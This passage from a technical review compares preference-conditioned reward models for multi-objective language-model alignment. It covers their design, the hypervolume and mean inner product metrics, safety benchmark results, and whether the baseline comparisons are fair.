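If an ARM could learn any set of rewards, the Pareto front of its training losses would have no dents. The ARM loss is convex in the reward differences, so averaging two models' reward differences gives losses no higher than the average of the two models' losses. Dents can appear when the network can't represent such an average, which is a real possibility with a rank-8 adapter. The same adapter also serves every preference vector, so training may worsen results at one weighting to improve them at others.

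### UniARM scales and shifts shared features

Xie and colleagues argue that PARM entangles features, with its shared part picking up features specific to one dimension and its preference-dependent part failing to capture them cleanly. They infer this from irregular output and don't measure it inside the network. To illustrate it, they chose a single prompt about vandalising a classroom. PARM's harmlessness score stayed between −38 and −32 as the weight on helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.5, then jumped to −5.6 at 0.4 and 15.7 at 0.3. UniARM's score rose from −44 to −16 as the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.5, then to 6 at 0.4 and 9 at 0.3.

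UniARM computes one set of features for all preferences and then adjusts them. Given an input vector h, an adapted matrix first produces the shared features:

h′ = (θ₀ + B₁W₁A₁)h

The preference vector enters through a short description of each dimension, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The ARM's embedding layer turns each description into a vector o_i, and the program mixes these in the requested proportions, o′ = Σ_i α_i o_i. Two small low-rank products convert o′ into a scaling vector γ and a shift vector η. The output is

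h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If h′ = (2, −1), γ = (0.5, −0.2) and η = (0.1, 0), the result is (3.1, −0.8). When γ and η are zero, the shared features pass through unchanged.

Both γ and η are linear in α, so UniARM's effective weights also move along a straight line as the preferences change. PARM adds a rank-4 term that extracts further features from the input, whereas UniARM adjusts existing features up or down and can do so for all 4,096 outputs of a matrix.

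The second novelty is a loss on the overall label, which shows which response the weighted oracle scores favour. UniARM minimises

Σ_i α_i · loss_i + λ · loss_overall

with λ = 0.5 in the safety experiment. Xie and colleagues describe the added term as regularisation that prevents overfitting to single dimensions. It also brings back some of the lost information about gap sizes. In the example with gaps of 6 and −2 and α = (0.3, 0.7), the individual oracle labels alone put a weight of 0.3 on the first response and 0.7 on the second, so the model learns to prefer the second. The overall label favours the first response, which raises its weight to 0.8. The best prediction for the first response then rises from 0.30 to 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.53, in agreement with the weighted sum.

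### Hypervolume and mean inner product

To compare methods, researchers generate text for a series of preference vectors and average the oracle scores on each dimension. The averages for each vector are the coordinates of one point.

Hypervolume (HV) is the size of the region that these points cover, measured from a reference point that represents a poor result. For example, if the reference point is (0, 0) and the results are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), each result covers the rectangle between it and the reference point, and together the rectangles cover an area of 6. Without the middle result, the area would be 5. Adding a result of (1, 1) wouldn't change the area, because the other results already cover its rectangle. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) would raise the area from 6 to 13, so hypervolumes are comparable only when the reference point is the same. Lin and colleagues and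 Xie and colleagues both define HV with a reference point z but don't give its value.

HV also doesn't depend on which request produced which result. Mean inner product (MIP) accounts for this by averaging the inner product of each request and its result. Suppose the requests (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) produce (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The inner products are 3, 2 and 3, so MIP is 2.67. If the first and last results swapped places, MIP would fall to 1.33 while HV stayed at 6.

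A high MIP still doesn't prove that a method follows requests. A model that always returned (4, 4) would have an MIP of 4, the best so far, while ignoring the preference vector. The metric also depends on the zero point of each oracle's scale. Adding 1 to all scores adds 1 to MIP, because the weights sum to one.

### Results on safety

Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested their methods with Alpaca-7B as the base model and PKU-SafeRLHF-10K as the data, using 11 preference vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, ran GenARM and PARM again on the same task, as baselines for a method of their own called CAGE. Each cell gives HV, then MIP:

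| Method | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79; 1.40 | 68.54; 1.61 | – |
| MOD | 89.96; 2.15 | 88.73; 2.36 | 114.05; 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.34; 0.80 | 97.68; 1.78 | 110.66; 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.38; 2.59 | 108.95; 2.75 | 102.64; 0.502 |
| UniARM | – | 129.16; 3.58 | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 261.26; 0.795 |

The last column uses a different scale from the other two, so its values can only be compared with each other. In the first two columns, PARM beats GenARM on both metrics, and UniARM beats PARM by 18.5% on HV and 30.2% on MIP. In the last column, PARM is slightly worse than GenARM.

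The same 7-billion-parameter reward models also guided Alpaca-65B. Lin and colleagues report an HV of 121.73 and an MIP of 3.46 for PARM, compared with 114.76 and 1.81 for GenARM. The UniARM paper reports an HV of 131.81 and an MIP of 3.76 for UniARM, 120.85 and 3.52 for PARM, and 111.72 and 1.99 for GenARM. PARM's HV lead over GenARM and UniARM's HV lead over PARM are both smaller with the larger base model.

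In one ablation, Lin and colleagues replaced PARM's adapter with SVD-LoRA, an earlier design in which the matrix W is diagonal and the preference weights only scale some of its entries. HV fell to 101.81 and MIP to 1.62, so a single conditioned model with this simpler adapter barely beats GenARM on HV. An adapter of the same size in which everything depended on the preference vector reached an HV of 104.42 and an MIP of 2.38, which supports keeping a part that is shared across preferences.

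Removing the overall-label loss from UniARM gave 123.53 and 3.23. The new adapter thus accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point gain in HV over PARM, and the extra loss for about 6. Also removing the shared part and using the whole rank for scaling and shifting lowered the results to 99.52 and 2.20. Xie and colleagues didn't try PARM's adapter with the overall-label loss. That test would be valuable because the loss could be added to PARM without any other change.

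The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. As a rough guide, PARM's HV differs by 4.4 points between the first two papers, even though they trained it with the same settings and the only change was the length limit for generated text, from 1,024 tokens to 512. The 5.6-point gain from the overall-label loss is only slightly larger.

### Is the comparison with GenARM fair?

In the safety experiments, PARM and UniARM were trained for two epochs and the GenARM baseline for one. A possible justification is that PARM multiplies each dimension's loss by α_i, which averages one half when there are two dimensions, so each label has the same total weight over two epochs as in one epoch of ordinary ARM training. But PARM's adapter still gets more updates, and common optimisers largely cancel a constant factor in the loss. A GenARM baseline trained for two epochs would have shown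 whether the extra epoch affected the comparison.

Lin and colleagues also ran a three-dimension test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, in which every method trained for one epoch. PARM still beat GenARM, with an HV of 82.12 against 44.38 and an MIP of 1.42 against 0.93, so extra training can't explain its advantage there. Xie and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models, but trained PARM and UniARM for three epochs and GenARM for one. UniARM had an HV of 125.62 and an MIP of 1.34, PARM had 119.16 and 1.21, and GenARM had 97.37 and 1.07.

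A more serious problem is that both papers trained GenARM's two models with β_r = 0.01, unlike the original, and didn't calibrate them. The comparison partly reflects a real advantage of PARM, since one model trained on both dimensions has no separate scores to calibrate. But a developer who is willing to calibrate two ARMs can't tell from it which method would do better.

GenARM's MIP is also unstable. With the same training settings, it was 0.80 in the first paper and 1.78 in the second, while its HV hardly changed. That difference of 0.98 is about as large as PARM's 0.97 lead over GenARM in the second paper. Lin and colleagues report a 224% improvement in MIP, but the second paper's figures give an improvement of 54%.

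The reversal that Chen and colleagues found adds to the doubt. They used PARM's official code, always chose the most probable token and scored 1,000 test prompts. GenARM's lead over PARM was small with Alpaca-7B but larger with Alpaca-65B, where GenARM scored 262.23 to PARM's 221.96 on HV and 0.722 to 0.657 on MIP. Like the other two teams, they were promoting their own method and had little reason to tune the baselines.

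CAGE keeps the separate ARMs but replaces the fixed weighted sum. At each token, an algorithm sets how much of each dimension's reward to apply by finding the equilibrium of a game between the dimensions. CAGE's large lead may be partly due to stronger guidance. It divides the rewards by 0.1, which allows a guidance strength of up to 10, whereas the safety tests in the PARM and UniARM papers used 1. Using the same algorithm with rewards from a single preference-conditioned model also improved on PARM, with an HV of 176.60 against 102.64. If that gain isn't due to guidance strength alone, a conditioned model contains useful information that PARM's sampling rule doesn't use.

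Every score in these comparisons comes from oracle reward models like those that labelled the training data. None of the three papers includes a human evaluation of the guided text.

The saving in computation is better established, though smaller than the k-fold inference speedup that Lin and colleagues claim for PARM with k dimensions. In their three-dimension test, generating 512 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model guided by 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took 38.96 seconds with PARM and 48.39 with GenARM. The base model accounts for most of that time. The saving grows with larger reward models. When Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide a 13-billion-parameter base model, generating 128 tokens took 8.69 seconds with PARM or UniARM and 18.61 with GenARM. UniARM is no slower than PARM because its scaling can be merged into the weights before generation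 starts.

### Which preference vectors to train on

The first step of PARM's training loop does not specify how to draw the preference vector. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to one. With two dimensions and both parameters equal to 1, every weighting is equally likely. With parameters of 0.5, about 41% of draws give one dimension more than 90% of the weight, compared with 20% with parameters of 1 and 0.2% with parameters of 5. According to Chen and colleagues, PARM uses 0.5, so it often trains near the extremes.

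*Which Preferences to Train On?* shows that the distribution of preference vectors used in training can matter a great deal. It trains a generator, LLaMA-2-7B, by reinforcement learning, with the preference vector written into the prompt in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated in the centre (parameters of 5) gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed to a narrow range.

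The paper's method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It draws preference vectors from the current Dirichlet distribution, generates responses and scores them by how they rank within the batch on each dimension. Then it shifts the distribution towards the preference vectors with the lowest weighted scores, draws new vectors and updates the generator with PPO. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 101.94 for training a separate model for each of 11 preference vectors. MAESTRO had the highest HV on all three pairs of dimensions tested, and it matched or beat the best fixed distribution on both pairs where the paper compared them.

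It also stayed ahead when reward models not used in training scored the same responses. One competitor, Rewards-in-Context, did well under the original reward models, but its performance dropped sharply under the new ones. PARM and UniARM haven't been tested this way.

A low weighted score doesn't necessarily mean that a preference vector needs more training. Suppose a perfect model returns (4, 0) and (0, 4) at the two ends and (2.5, 2.5) in the middle. Its weighted scores are 4, 4 and 2.5, so MAESTRO's rule would shift training towards the middle even though the model can't improve there.

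The same difficulty would arise if a developer applied the idea to PARM and used the training loss to find weightings where the model is undertrained. For a pair with conflicting oracle labels, the lowest possible weighted loss is −α₁ log α₁ − α₂ log α₂. This is 0.69 at equal weights, 0.33 at (0.9, 0.1) and zero when one weight is 1, so even a perfect ARM would look undertrained near equal weights. A better rule would compare the loss at each preference vector with the lowest loss achievable there, which a developer could estimate by training a few ARMs at fixed weightings.
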